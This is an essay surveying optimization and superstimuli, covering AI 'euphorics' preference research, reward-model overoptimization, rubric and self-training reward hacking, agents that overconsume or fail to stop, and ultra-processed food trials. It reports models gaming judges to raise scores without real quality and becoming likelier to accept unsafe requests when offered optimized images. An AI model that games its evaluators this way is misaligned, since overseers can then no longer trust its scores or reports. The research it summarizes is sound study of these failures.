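In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2025), Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg built a sampler for diffusion models, the image generators that start with noise and remove it step by step. The sampler steers towards images of higher probability than the usual samplers ever produce. It produced cartoons or blurry pictures, depending on the settings, even when the training data contained no cartoons.

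In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) worked out which translation a neural network gave the highest probability for each sentence in a standard English-German test set. For more than half the sentences, it was an empty translation, containing no words. The program had been usable only because its normal search was too weak to find the highest-probability translation. Short translations have an advantage because every word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, and a sentence with many good translations has to divide its probability among them. Some of the result is also model error, because a good model would give hardly any probability to an empty translation.

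Classifiers and generative models therefore fail in opposite ways when someone maximizes their scores. The image that a classifier scores highest as a dog is a caricature, with everything that distinguishes dogs from other things, whether or not such an image could exist. The dog image that a generative model scores highest is bland, because it leaves out whatever varies from dog to dog. A sample from a good generative model avoids both faults. A quantilizer with q = 1 also just samples. The face generator in the Liemond debate was so much safer than a search for the highest-scoring face because it sampled too.

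A richer concept doesn't solve the problem with the coin, because the model of the coin was already perfect. However, the problem arises only for an agent that wants its creations to be as probable as possible. An AI that wanted to create the most typical human might have this problem, while one that wanted people to be healthy would have different problems.

### Optimizing what a language model prefers

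Classifiers have concepts but no preferences. The closest experiment to a superstimulus for a language model is in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026), which measured what models prefer and then searched for the inputs they prefer most.

The measurement relies on forced choices, as Williams (2026) describes in *Do bots feel bad?*. The researchers gave a model two conversation transcripts, such as a creative collaboration and a dull clerical task, formatted as though the model had taken part in both. They asked which had made it "more happy / less sad", and the model had to answer A or B. They also compared images and audio clips. The study covered 56 models.

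From many such answers, the researchers fitted a utility to each option. In the *Thurstonian* model they used, an option has an average value μ and a spread σ, because a model doesn't always judge it the same way. The chance that the model picks A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A leads B by 1 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should pick A about 92% of the time. Fitting these numbers takes a lot of questions. In a replication of the earlier method on which Ren's team built, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used between 136 and 168 outcomes in each domain and a median of about 9,100 forced choices per fit. It presented every sampled pair in both orders, to balance out any habit of answering A.

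The models' answers were coherent enough for the fit to work, and larger models' answers were more coherent. The researchers also asked models to rate how happy an experience had made them on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings correlated moderately with the forced choices (0.47 on average).

The team then searched for inputs, and Ren told Fortune's Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that they optimized only for whether the model preferred A or B. The researchers called the winning inputs *euphorics* and made them as text, images or "soft prompts", which are strings of numbers fed to the model in place of words. The same method can produce inputs that models strongly avoid. The researchers made some to check their measurements, but they warn against scaling up such work because nobody knows whether models have experiences that matter.

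### Readable texts and noisy images

The researchers generated the texts with reinforcement learning, giving a reward when the model preferred a text in a hypothetical comparison. The example they published for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from China, is readable. It lists sunlight through leaves, a breeze, children laughing, new bread, soft grass under bare feet, a loved one's hand and a warm cup of tea, and ends with single words for feeling peaceful, grateful and safe.

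People like every item on the list, but the items seem to rank oddly high. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that models preferred descriptions of cosy afternoons to curing cancer and, in some contrived comparisons, chose the text over saving a human life. The text piles up pleasant details much as the "baseball" image piled up stitching, and the models' choices give those details more weight than the scale of what is at stake. The question could explain part of this, since many people asked which of two things would make them happier might pick the afternoon without believing that it matters more.

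The search adjusted the pixels of each 256-by-256 image directly by gradient descent. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* describes one run that started from random noise, which Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a version of the model that accepts images, scored at about −2. After about 75 of the 500 steps, the image scored higher than the best natural image, and its score eventually levelled off near +4.5. The finished image still looks like coloured static to a person.

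The models described these images as kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a garden with deer and butterflies. The noise apparently triggers the same internal features that pleasant pictures do. The models have quite ordinary preferences but mistake the noise for things they prefer.

When the researchers had models rank 30 images together with 644 short texts, the optimized images ranked above 97% to 100% of the texts, including one about curing cancer and one about ending world hunger. The ranking is stronger evidence than the score of +4.5, because when an option wins nearly every comparison, the fitting method has little information for estimating the size of its lead.

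Much of the difference between the texts and the images probably comes from the search. A program can't change a word by a tiny amount, and text that has to be readable as language leaves less room for strange solutions. The image search could change 196,608 numbers in any direction. Fort and Whitaker's results suggest that a more restricted image search might have found recognizable kittens.

*Visual Persuasion* (2026) uses a restricted search of this kind. To study the choices of AI agents that look at pictures, it optimizes naturalistic edits to an image instead of adding noise. Such edits are closer to what a seller's photographer does, and a person looking at the winning picture would have less reason to suspect anything. Collecting natural photographs and hoping that they vary in the right ways would be slower and could miss the features that matter to the agent.

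The noisy images and the text that win these searches also raise different worries about an AI that cares for people. A noisy image resembles the lifeless doll with the perfect smile, because a model that learned it was only static might rate it lower. The text is more like Habryka's idealized human, because the model can read everything there is to know about it and still prefers it.

### Models that keep choosing the stimulus

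A high rating could result from a peculiarity of the question, so the researchers also tested whether models would seek out the images. They offered a model four identical-looking options, each leading to a different pool of images: optimized, attractive natural, unattractive natural, and optimized to be disliked. The model had to explore the options for four rounds and could then choose freely.

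*AI "Euphorics" Experiments* reports that over 100 rounds, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose the optimized pool 61% of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78%, and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82%. Random choice would give 25%. The two Qwen 2.5 models are the only pair from the same family, and the larger one chose the optimized pool more often. This is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were more resistant to superstimuli, though a single pair is weak evidence.

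The images also raised the average self-rating from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and made the models write more cheerfully, although the search had used only the forced choices. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding barely changed, so the images weren't just making the models malfunction. Models also became more willing to go along with unsafe requests when the researchers offered the images as a reward. The increase was usually less than 10 percentage points and mostly less than 5, though news coverage compared the results to addiction.

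An image optimized for one model had little or no effect on another. This is surprising because adversarial examples for classifiers often transfer between models, which Davis treats as evidence that those examples depend on real features of the world. Images that work on only one model seem to depend more on that model's quirks. If that is right, rating the winning image with a second model would expose many of these superstimuli. The check would be weaker if the searcher could optimize against both models at once.

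Like the gull chicks, the models in this experiment were given stimuli that researchers had designed. The researchers made the images using gradients that the models couldn't compute for themselves, and included them among the options. The models did compare four options and keep returning to the best, but that search was tiny compared with the one that produced the images. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an outside search can find something a model will keep choosing, but hardly any evidence about whether a model would start such a search itself.

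The experiment also does not test Turner's argument that a reflective agent avoids inputs that it expects will fool it. The models were not told that the images were optimized noise, so they had no particular reason to be wary. A version in which the model learned how each pool was made before choosing would come much closer to testing the argument.

### Whether the preferences are feelings

*AI Wellbeing* uses words such as "happy", "pleasure" and "euphoric", but it calls what it measures *functional* wellbeing, and its abstract grants that current AI systems "are not necessarily conscious". Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, argued in October 2026 that even the functional claim goes too far. States that feel good or bad to be in, like pain or enjoyment, are called *valenced*. Consciousness aside, they have typical causes and effects, and Williams thinks researchers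 haven't shown that anything in language models has enough of these.

The same answers could have other causes. A model might prefer one conversation to another without feeling any pleasure, as a person might prefer a tax form to be blue. It might judge that one is better, or it might be playing a helpful assistant and answering as that character would. Asking which experience made it happier assumes that it can be happy, which may encourage it to play along. Jeff Sebo, who directs a centre on the ethics of minds at New York University, raised the same possibility with Gioino.

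Some of Ren's other evidence is open to similar doubts. Models that could end a conversation did so more often in the kinds of conversation they rated badly. Williams finds this closer to real evidence of valence than most, but notes that the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Models may also have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could explain both the low ratings and the early exits.

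Williams also objects that the study had no matching test of whether models seek *more* of what they rate highly. The four-option test looks very much like one, which weakens this objection. It doesn't settle the larger dispute, because an agent with preferences but no feelings would also keep going back to the option it preferred.

Williams also distinguishes a fitted utility that only summarizes an agent's choices from a quantity inside the agent that produces them, and this distinction matters more for the question of superstimuli. Ren's team could predict choices from a model's internal activity with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% they got from the fitted utilities, but they didn't test whether changing that activity changed the choices. Gilg and colleagues did, in another 2026 study that Williams discusses. Pushing one model's activity along a "preference" direction could make it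 pick a task it would otherwise have passed over. The same method had no effect on a larger model, and removing the direction from the first model left its ordinary choices almost unchanged.

Turner's claim that values are many small rules, with no number for anyone to maximize, could therefore still be true of these models. But the experiment shows that an outside searcher doesn't need such a number. Ren's team used only the model's tendency to answer A or B to guide a search to inputs far outside anything the model normally receives.

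Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, are more optimistic than Williams about measuring states of this kind. They argue that such states affect what models do, whatever their moral status, and that developers should monitor and shape them for safety's sake. They propose checking whether several measures agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. For a model fine-tuned to change such a state, they also propose checking whether it still differs from the original when both have the same conversation history. The optimized images do fairly well on the first two checks, since they changed models' self-ratings and writing style and led models to return to them in the four-option test. The third check doesn't apply, because the images change a model's input and not its training.

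Even if Jhaveri and colleagues are right, the preferences that Ren's team measured concern what a model itself reads, sees or does. The text about a warm afternoon mentions children and a loved one, but a model that picks it isn't looking after anybody. Caring about someone else involves a different kind of choice, such as the dog lover's choice between a more appealing dog and the dog at home. The closest the experiment comes to this is a comparison in which models chose the text over saving a hypothetical life. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the utilities that researchers fit to such answers and how models behave, so the answers may poorly predict what a model would do if a real person's life depended on it.

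## Models that search against a model's judgement, including their own

Ren's team made its images with gradients and then showed the highest-scoring ones to a model. Developers of language models routinely run much larger searches, each of which produces a new version of a model instead of an image. A judge, usually another network, scores the model's answers, and training changes the model until its answers score higher. In some methods the model scores its own answers, which is close to the case of the dog lover who both designs and grades the dogs.

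A training program does the selecting, so this isn't quite self-search. The resulting model need not have high scores as a goal or be a grader-optimizer in Turner's sense, but the search can still find the judge's mistakes.

### The rise and fall of the true score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how the quality of answers changes as a search optimizes harder against a learned judge. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" judge instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then searched for answers that a smaller judge scored highly, and checked those answers with the gold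 judge.

They searched in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a model writes *n* answers and the copy picks the one it scores highest, much as the vet picks from *n* designs. In reinforcement learning, the copy's scores are used to gradually train the model that writes the answers. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the copy's score kept rising.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so *d* is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. If *R* is the gain in gold score, the results fit

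R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how quickly the true score improves at first, and β sets how quickly further search undoes the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula based on results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain then peaks at 1.25, when about 1,400 answers are compared. If a better judge halves β, the peak gain doubles to 2.5, and the curve doesn't turn down until about 200 billion answers. These numbers are invented and go far beyond anything the researchers tested, but they show how a modest improvement in a judge can allow a much larger search.

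Larger copies produced better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for copies of every size, so the larger ones did better because their β was smaller. More training data also helped, although copies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

A more capable searcher didn't do more damage. When the researchers replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the two judges' scores hardly changed. This is mild evidence against the expectation that smarter agents will find smaller flaws. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and neither model could study the judge and plan how to fool it.

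If the copy's errors were independent, light-tailed noise, the gold score would keep rising instead of falling. So either the errors have heavy tails, or the copy makes systematic mistakes about the kinds of answer that a long search finds.

### How much a judge has to learn

The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold judge had 70 billion parameters, and their copies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the copies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions.

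When the amount of search was tuned to give the best true score, the gain grew roughly as √(log M), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling what 600 comparisons gave would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion. For the smallest copies, log M fitted almost as well, but for the larger copies √(log M) fitted clearly better. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

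Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit in a simplified model, where the answers' true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with spread σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

*K* is the allowed KL divergence and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so searching more widely is pointless once the judge's information is exhausted. For best-of-n, the number of answers worth comparing therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons the judge was trained on.

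This is less alarming than the 2022 curves, but the model assumes the judge has no systematic error. Its proofs use a judge that scores each answer at its expected value given the data. Such a judge gives an average score to every answer it has no data on, so searching too hard wastes effort but doesn't make the answers worse than average. A real network extrapolates, and can give its highest scores to answers unlike any in its training data.

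Recent work on rubrics suggests that this is what goes wrong. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and many developers now have a language model score answers against one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and describes training that raises the score by increasing the bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) adds that the bias can't be constant. Every 20 training steps, the paper compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family on the same answers. A judge that overrated every answer by the same amount would still give scores that rose and fell with true quality. If true quality falls while the training judge's scores rise, the model must be moving towards answers that the judge overrates by more.

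A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same rise and fall across model sizes and training methods, including methods that use no separate judge. Its description of the decline as a "structural guarantee" is too strong, because the outcome depends on the kind of errors the judge makes.

If the judge is crude enough, true performance may never rise. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions with a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while a measure of true performance stayed near zero. The copies of the gold judge, by contrast, had learned enough about good answers for a moderate search to help.

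### A model that marks its own essays

Search also happens while a model is in use, without any training. An agent can write a program, test it, revise it and keep the version that scores best. In an early study in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had agents do this on two sets of tasks. The measured score improved but performance on the real task didn't in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics chips and 46.8% of attempts at algorithm problems.

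In those tasks, the score came from a test outside the model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used the same language model to score and rewrite 23 college application essays by real students. One instance of GPT-3.5 scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, another rewrote it, and the two repeated this five times. The researchers did the same with GPT-4. They then hired 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities, and three of them graded each version without seeing the other versions.

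GPT-3.5 as judge scored the original essays about the same as people did. It then scored its own rewrites much higher than people did, and by the last round the human scores were falling. The judge and the human raters agreed that grammar and punctuation improved steadily, but the human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one rewrite or dropped. With GPT-4, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was smaller, and the human scores were still rising in the later rounds.

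Five rewrites is a tiny search, but each one builds on the last, as in Turner's loop for making diamonds. Pan and colleagues think the writer and the judge share blind spots because they are the same network, so the essay drifts towards something both misjudge.

Two of their other results suggest that the model's standard for a good essay wasn't the main problem. GPT-3.5 overrated the essays only after taking part in the conversation that produced them. When it marked each version without that conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. When the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant.

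This finding is more encouraging for self-search than the main result, because the same model could recognize the high marks as errors when it read the essay fresh. An agent that wanted good essays, and not just high marks, could have a new instance check the winning essay with one more reading. The check would work less well if the agent started searching for essays that also satisfied the new instance.

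### Training on agreement with oneself

Training allows a longer search than five rewrites. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters, without giving it any correct answers. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The most common answer to each problem counted as correct, and every solution that reached it earned a reward.

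Training a model on the majority vote of its own answers can work because a majority is usually more reliable than a single attempt. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. The majority of 32 attempts will be right about 87% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 87% of the time, and training will reinforce the mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training on majority votes drives the probability of the answer the model initially favoured towards 1, even if that answer is wrong.

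At its best, self-training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, self-training did about as well as training on the correct answers. With the largest, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept helping. Accuracy also collapsed with one of the other two training sets, after more than two passes through its 12,000 problems.

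During the collapse, the reward rose sharply to near its maximum. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, so its attempts all agreed with each other. A judge that checks only for agreement gives such answers the highest score, even though they don't solve the problems. Shafayat and colleagues could keep the peak performance by stopping training in time, but they needed some problems with known answers to tell when to stop.

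*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of such rewards. Some measure agreement between attempts, and others measure how confident the model is in its own words. One rewards outputs the model considers probable, much like the searches for the most probable photograph or translation. All of them produced early gains and a later collapse. The paper also showed mathematically that these rewards make a model more certain of the answers it already favoured, and found that the timing of the collapse depended more on the model than on the training settings.

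He and colleagues found two cases where self-judgement didn't lead to the usual collapse. One was training on a small set of problems, even when the model's initial majority answer was wrong on every one. The other was *self-verification*, where the model checks a proposed solution instead of counting how often it comes up. Self-verification kept improving the model, though they call the evidence preliminary.

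Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people can see at a glance which two numbers multiply to make 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 times 97 does. The result of this check depends on arithmetic, so a model can't raise its score just by becoming more consistent. Refinements of majority voting can make a wrong answer less likely to take hold, but the reward still depends on what the model tends to say, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out.

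It is unclear how far self-verification could help an AI that cares about people. Such an AI may have to judge whether an uploaded mind is still the person it came from, and it can't check that judgement the way it can check a multiplication.

### What a judge knows and what its verdicts reward

A model can collapse and still keep its knowledge of a subject. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models before and after majority voting had ruined their answers to mathematics problems. Their scores on programming and general knowledge barely changed. Much of their mathematical reasoning also stayed orderly, unlike the random text in the earlier study, but they put a consistent, wrong answer in the final box. Rewards for confidence did more damage because they concentrated the model's probability on a small set of words.

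So a network may contain a rich concept of correct mathematics while its reward uses almost none of it. In the majority-vote experiments, the reward came from counting matching answers, so the model's understanding affected it only through what the model wrote. Similarly, an AI could understand people very well and still harm them if its training or its own planning relies on a narrow signal, such as how strongly an imagined scene registers as "happy humans".

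Using the whole concept as the judge would help, but possibly not enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, measures in bits how much information a stand-in goal gives about the true one. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the stand-in causes a catastrophe unless the number of bits is astronomical. With fewer bits, the agent would do better to ignore the stand-in. Limiting what the agent can do allows it to improve on the status quo with only a modest number of bits, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' law".

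The theorem supports the same conclusion about richness as the example of the second vet, whose concept was nearly perfect and still failed in a large search. It doesn't establish how many bits a learned concept of humans contains, or whether real outcomes resemble those in the model. The reward-model results are less extreme, since better judges led to better results at every amount of search the researchers could run. But those judges were copying another network's verdicts about ordinary chatbot answers, which is much easier than judging every possible future for humanity.

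### Whether agents stop at enough

In all these experiments, somebody set up the search and told the model or the training program to raise a score. That leaves open whether an agent built from a language model would maximize if the task called for moderation.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small, now old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The models played simple text games in which the right strategy was to keep a quantity within limits or to balance two quantities. Each game lasted 100 steps, and each model played each game 10 times. At every step the model saw the full history and a separate score for each objective.

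Both models mostly succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target. With two independent quantities, they often kept both near their targets for a while, then drove one far past its target. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini kept adding to a quantity whose target was 100 until it was about 11,000 over. On the second-to-last step, it earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for exceeding the target.

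An agent that maximized its total score would never have done this, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare it to a runaway optimizer. Near the end, the model added 310, 315, 320 and 325, which looks more like continuing a pattern. The researchers' possible explanations include self-imitation and a learned tendency to maximize when uncertain. In another run, the same model kept adding to a quantity that was already more than 200 too high, but it had cut the amount it added from 10 to 3, which doesn't fit a drive for more either.

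In a game with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all its effort into one of two goods for about 90 steps. The last ten units of that good earned it about 0.9 points, while the same effort spent on the other would have earned about 6.3. An explicit reminder to balance the two improved results but didn't prevent every failure. In a game about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini took too little. With the stock at its maximum of 20, it cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4, although it could have taken 5 every time without reducing the stock.

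The researchers didn't report how often each failure occurred. In a post about the study, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say that some runs succeeded to the end, and that models usually didn't recover once they went wrong.

More models have played a shared-fishery game in which several copies of a model decide each month how much to catch from a stock that regrows. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and the Llama and Qwen models typically took more than 70% of the fish at the first harvest, and the stock collapsed within two months. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half and kept fishing for the full 12 months. GPT-4o mini overfished with other copies but took too little when alone, so it had no fixed tendency to take as much as possible. In another replication, Van Erven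 and colleagues (2025) found that models trained for reasoning did better than general models of similar size, and that newer models did better when nobody spelled out the limits.

Holding back is still harder for agents than acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models pairs of similar tasks, one to carry out and one to leave alone. The models correctly carried out 80.6% of the tasks they should have, but held back on only 59.1% of those they should have left alone. This bias towards action could do harm even when an agent isn't searching for extremes, as with the AI that builds a paradise for nematodes.

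Other agents stop too soon. *Push Your Agent* (2026) asked agents to find between 10 and 100 items in collections of code. Many submitted the same items repeatedly or quit before finding the required number. In one standard set-up, GPT-5.4 succeeded on only 30.6% of the tasks.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), the closest test of self-search, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. A model could draft a new prompt, try it in test conversations, adopt it, and either continue or declare that it was finished. In a third of the 54 runs, the model was assigned the goal of making itself happier, in another third the goal of making itself better, and in the rest it had no assigned goal.

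Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, and Opus usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs. Grok-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3 Pro fell in between. The choice of model usually mattered more than the goal, so a model that stopped under other goals generally also stopped when told to seek happiness.

A model that says it is finished may have judged the result good enough, or it may have learned that modest changes look more sensible. Either way, the search was small, since the models could compare only a few prompts at a time. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's runs beyond the usual limit of 20 rounds, and at round 101 the model was still adding material such as "crisis de-escalation frameworks". The values stated in its prompts, including honesty and clarity, remained at the end, but Stroganov measured only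 what the prompts contained, not how the model behaved.

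## Markets and breeders as searchers

Food companies and dog breeders were searching for what appeals to people long before any of these models existed. A manufacturer that tests recipes and keeps the ones that sell does to its customers roughly what Ren's team did to Qwen, but without using gradients.

### Why competition produces superstimuli

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) argues that ordinary competition is enough to produce superstimuli. Its main example is a candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything hunter-gatherers could find. Taste used to be a fair guide to which foods were good for people. Manufacturers can now make food tastier without making it more nourishing, and they have less incentive to make it healthy because people can't taste whether it is.

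Suppose several firms sell similar snacks. One changes its recipe and gains customers, so it keeps the change, and its rivals have to match it or lose sales. Yudkowsky describes the incentive as being "5% more tempting" than the current leader. If each round added 5%, the snack would be about twice as tempting after 15 rounds. The firms don't need to know why a change works, and the customer, like the puppy buyer, sees only the recipes that survive.

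Firms have a reason to stop before they ruin their customers, since a gamer who loses their job can't pay a subscription. But Yudkowsky argues that game companies also compete with each other, and that a game 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's players, though these figures are guesses. He reports that at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest, but accepts that such cases were exceptions.

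The essay's last example, which is about care, comes from Simon Funk's novel *After Life*, where artificial children who are cuter and more fun to raise than real ones gradually replace humanity. Yudkowsky calls this fictional evidence, but suggests that birth rates may fall because the market keeps improving the alternatives to having children, while changing nappies doesn't get any more appealing.

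Commenters under the essay objected that buyers can foresee the danger. One had never bought *World of Warcraft* because they expected to become addicted, and argued that a game could lose sales by being too addictive. Another said that people too tempted by candy bars can choose to work somewhere without a candy machine. By this commenter's summary of the economics, such self-control methods are good enough unless people underestimate how much they need them. Someone else pointed to the sweets beside supermarket checkouts, where customers have to wait.

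If buyers act on their second thoughts, sellers have to satisfy those as well as the first impulse, which is harder. But this protects buyers only if they recognize the problem before the habit forms.

### What the food trials found

Researchers have measured the effect best in food. ABC News' *Is it the food or how it's processed?* (2026) explains that the Brazilian researcher Carlos Monteiro and colleagues proposed in 2009 to classify foods by how processed they are. The highest of their four categories, now called *ultra-processed*, consists of industrial products that nobody could make in a home kitchen. It includes most sodas, potato chips and frozen pizzas, and supplies more than half of the American diet.

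*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomized trial of how much people eat on an ultra-processed diet. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for 28 days. They ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. The staff offered each person about twice the calories they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. The two menus had nearly the same calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre.

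People ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed menu. They gained 0.9 kg during those two weeks and lost 0.9 kg during the other two.

People rated the ultra-processed menu about as pleasant as the other menu, though they should have enjoyed it more if it were a superstimulus of the candy-bar kind. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had about 85% more calories per gram. Tinbergen counted pecks because a gull chick can't report how much it likes a striped rod. If we similarly count what people ate, the ultra-processed menu drew the stronger response. A firm that keeps whatever sells could therefore end up with food that people eat more of without liking it more.

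Kevin Hall then designed a second trial to separate the possible causes. It compared four diets, each eaten for a week, that differed in calorie density and in the share of *hyper-palatable* foods, which combine ingredients such as fat, sugar and salt in proportions that supposedly make them hard to stop eating. Hall (2024) presented interim results for 18 people in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*. The table shows what the meals contained and the most likely explanation for the differences in intake.

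| Diet | Energy from ultra-processed food | Energy from hyper-palatable food | Kilocalories per gram, without drinks | Change in daily intake from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-processed, dense, hyper-palatable | 88% | 74% | 1.95 | – |
| Ultra-processed, dense | 80% | 56% | 1.90 | about −200 |
| Ultra-processed only | 81% | 55% | 1.01 | about −630 |
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 | about −170 |

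The first and last diets differed by about 1,000 kilocalories a day. The three smaller differences on Hall's slides add up to that total, so they are probably the steps between neighbouring diets. Nestle (2024), in *Ultra-processed foods and calories*, instead treats the 630-kilocalorie difference as the gap between the first diet and the third. If the differences are steps, calorie density explains most of the effect, and chance could account for the other two differences. People again rated all the meals about equally pleasant, and this time they ate them at about the same speed. BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* lists the trial as completed in August 2025 with 66 participants.

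Eating speed can still matter on its own. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two diets for two weeks each. Both diets were about 95% ultra-processed and people liked them equally, but the foods in one had textures that slow eating. People ate 369 fewer kilocalories a day on that diet, and the difference didn't shrink over the two weeks. All of the food was on sale in the Netherlands, so the same market supplies both fast and slow products. Ultra-processing is therefore a poor guide to how far a food has moved towards being a superstimulus.

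### The dispute over the cause

Longer or differently designed trials have found smaller effects. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) sent free meals to 55 adults in England, who were assigned to follow each of two diets for eight weeks. Both diets met the official British guide to healthy eating. People lost 2.06% of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food.

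Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, notes that nobody left the English trial while eating ultra-processed food, but 18% left while eating the minimally processed diet. This may be the most relevant result for sellers, who need customers to come back. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, add that people found the minimally processed food less appealing, and that the diets differed in weight loss only in the first of the two periods.

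*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) tested whether an ultra-processed diet changes how much people eat afterwards. Its 27 participants, aged 18 to 25, ate fixed amounts for two weeks and then served themselves from a buffet. Overall, they ate no more after the ultra-processed diet, but those aged 18 to 21 ate more.

Rutigliani and colleagues think that even Hall's original effect was temporary. Intake on the ultra-processed menu fell by about 25 kilocalories each day, and they calculate that the gap between the two menus would have nearly closed after two more weeks. But this calculation extends a straight line from 14 days of data, so it can't settle the question. Intake on the unprocessed menu may have been falling too, by about 8 kilocalories a day, and in the second week of each diet the gap was still 459 kilocalories a day.

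In June 2026 several researchers, including Forde, argued in the journal *Science* that processing itself probably doesn't explain the results of ultra-processed food trials. According to the University of Liverpool's *Experts highlight limits of evidence from ultraprocessed food trials* (2026), they attribute the results to soft texture, high calorie density, a lot of saturated fat and salt, and too little fibre and protein. Jules Griffin of the University of Aberdeen replied, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Perspective piece on ultra-processed foods* (2026), that others had already proposed soft texture as one reason people overeat these foods. Griffin also noted that large observational studies still link ultra-processed food to disease after adjusting for sugar, salt, saturated fat and fibre. According to a review from the same month, *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic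 risk*, much the same trials consistently show harm.

Processing may have some effect even when nutrients match. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match*, reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin substantially more than a nearly identical meal of less processed food.

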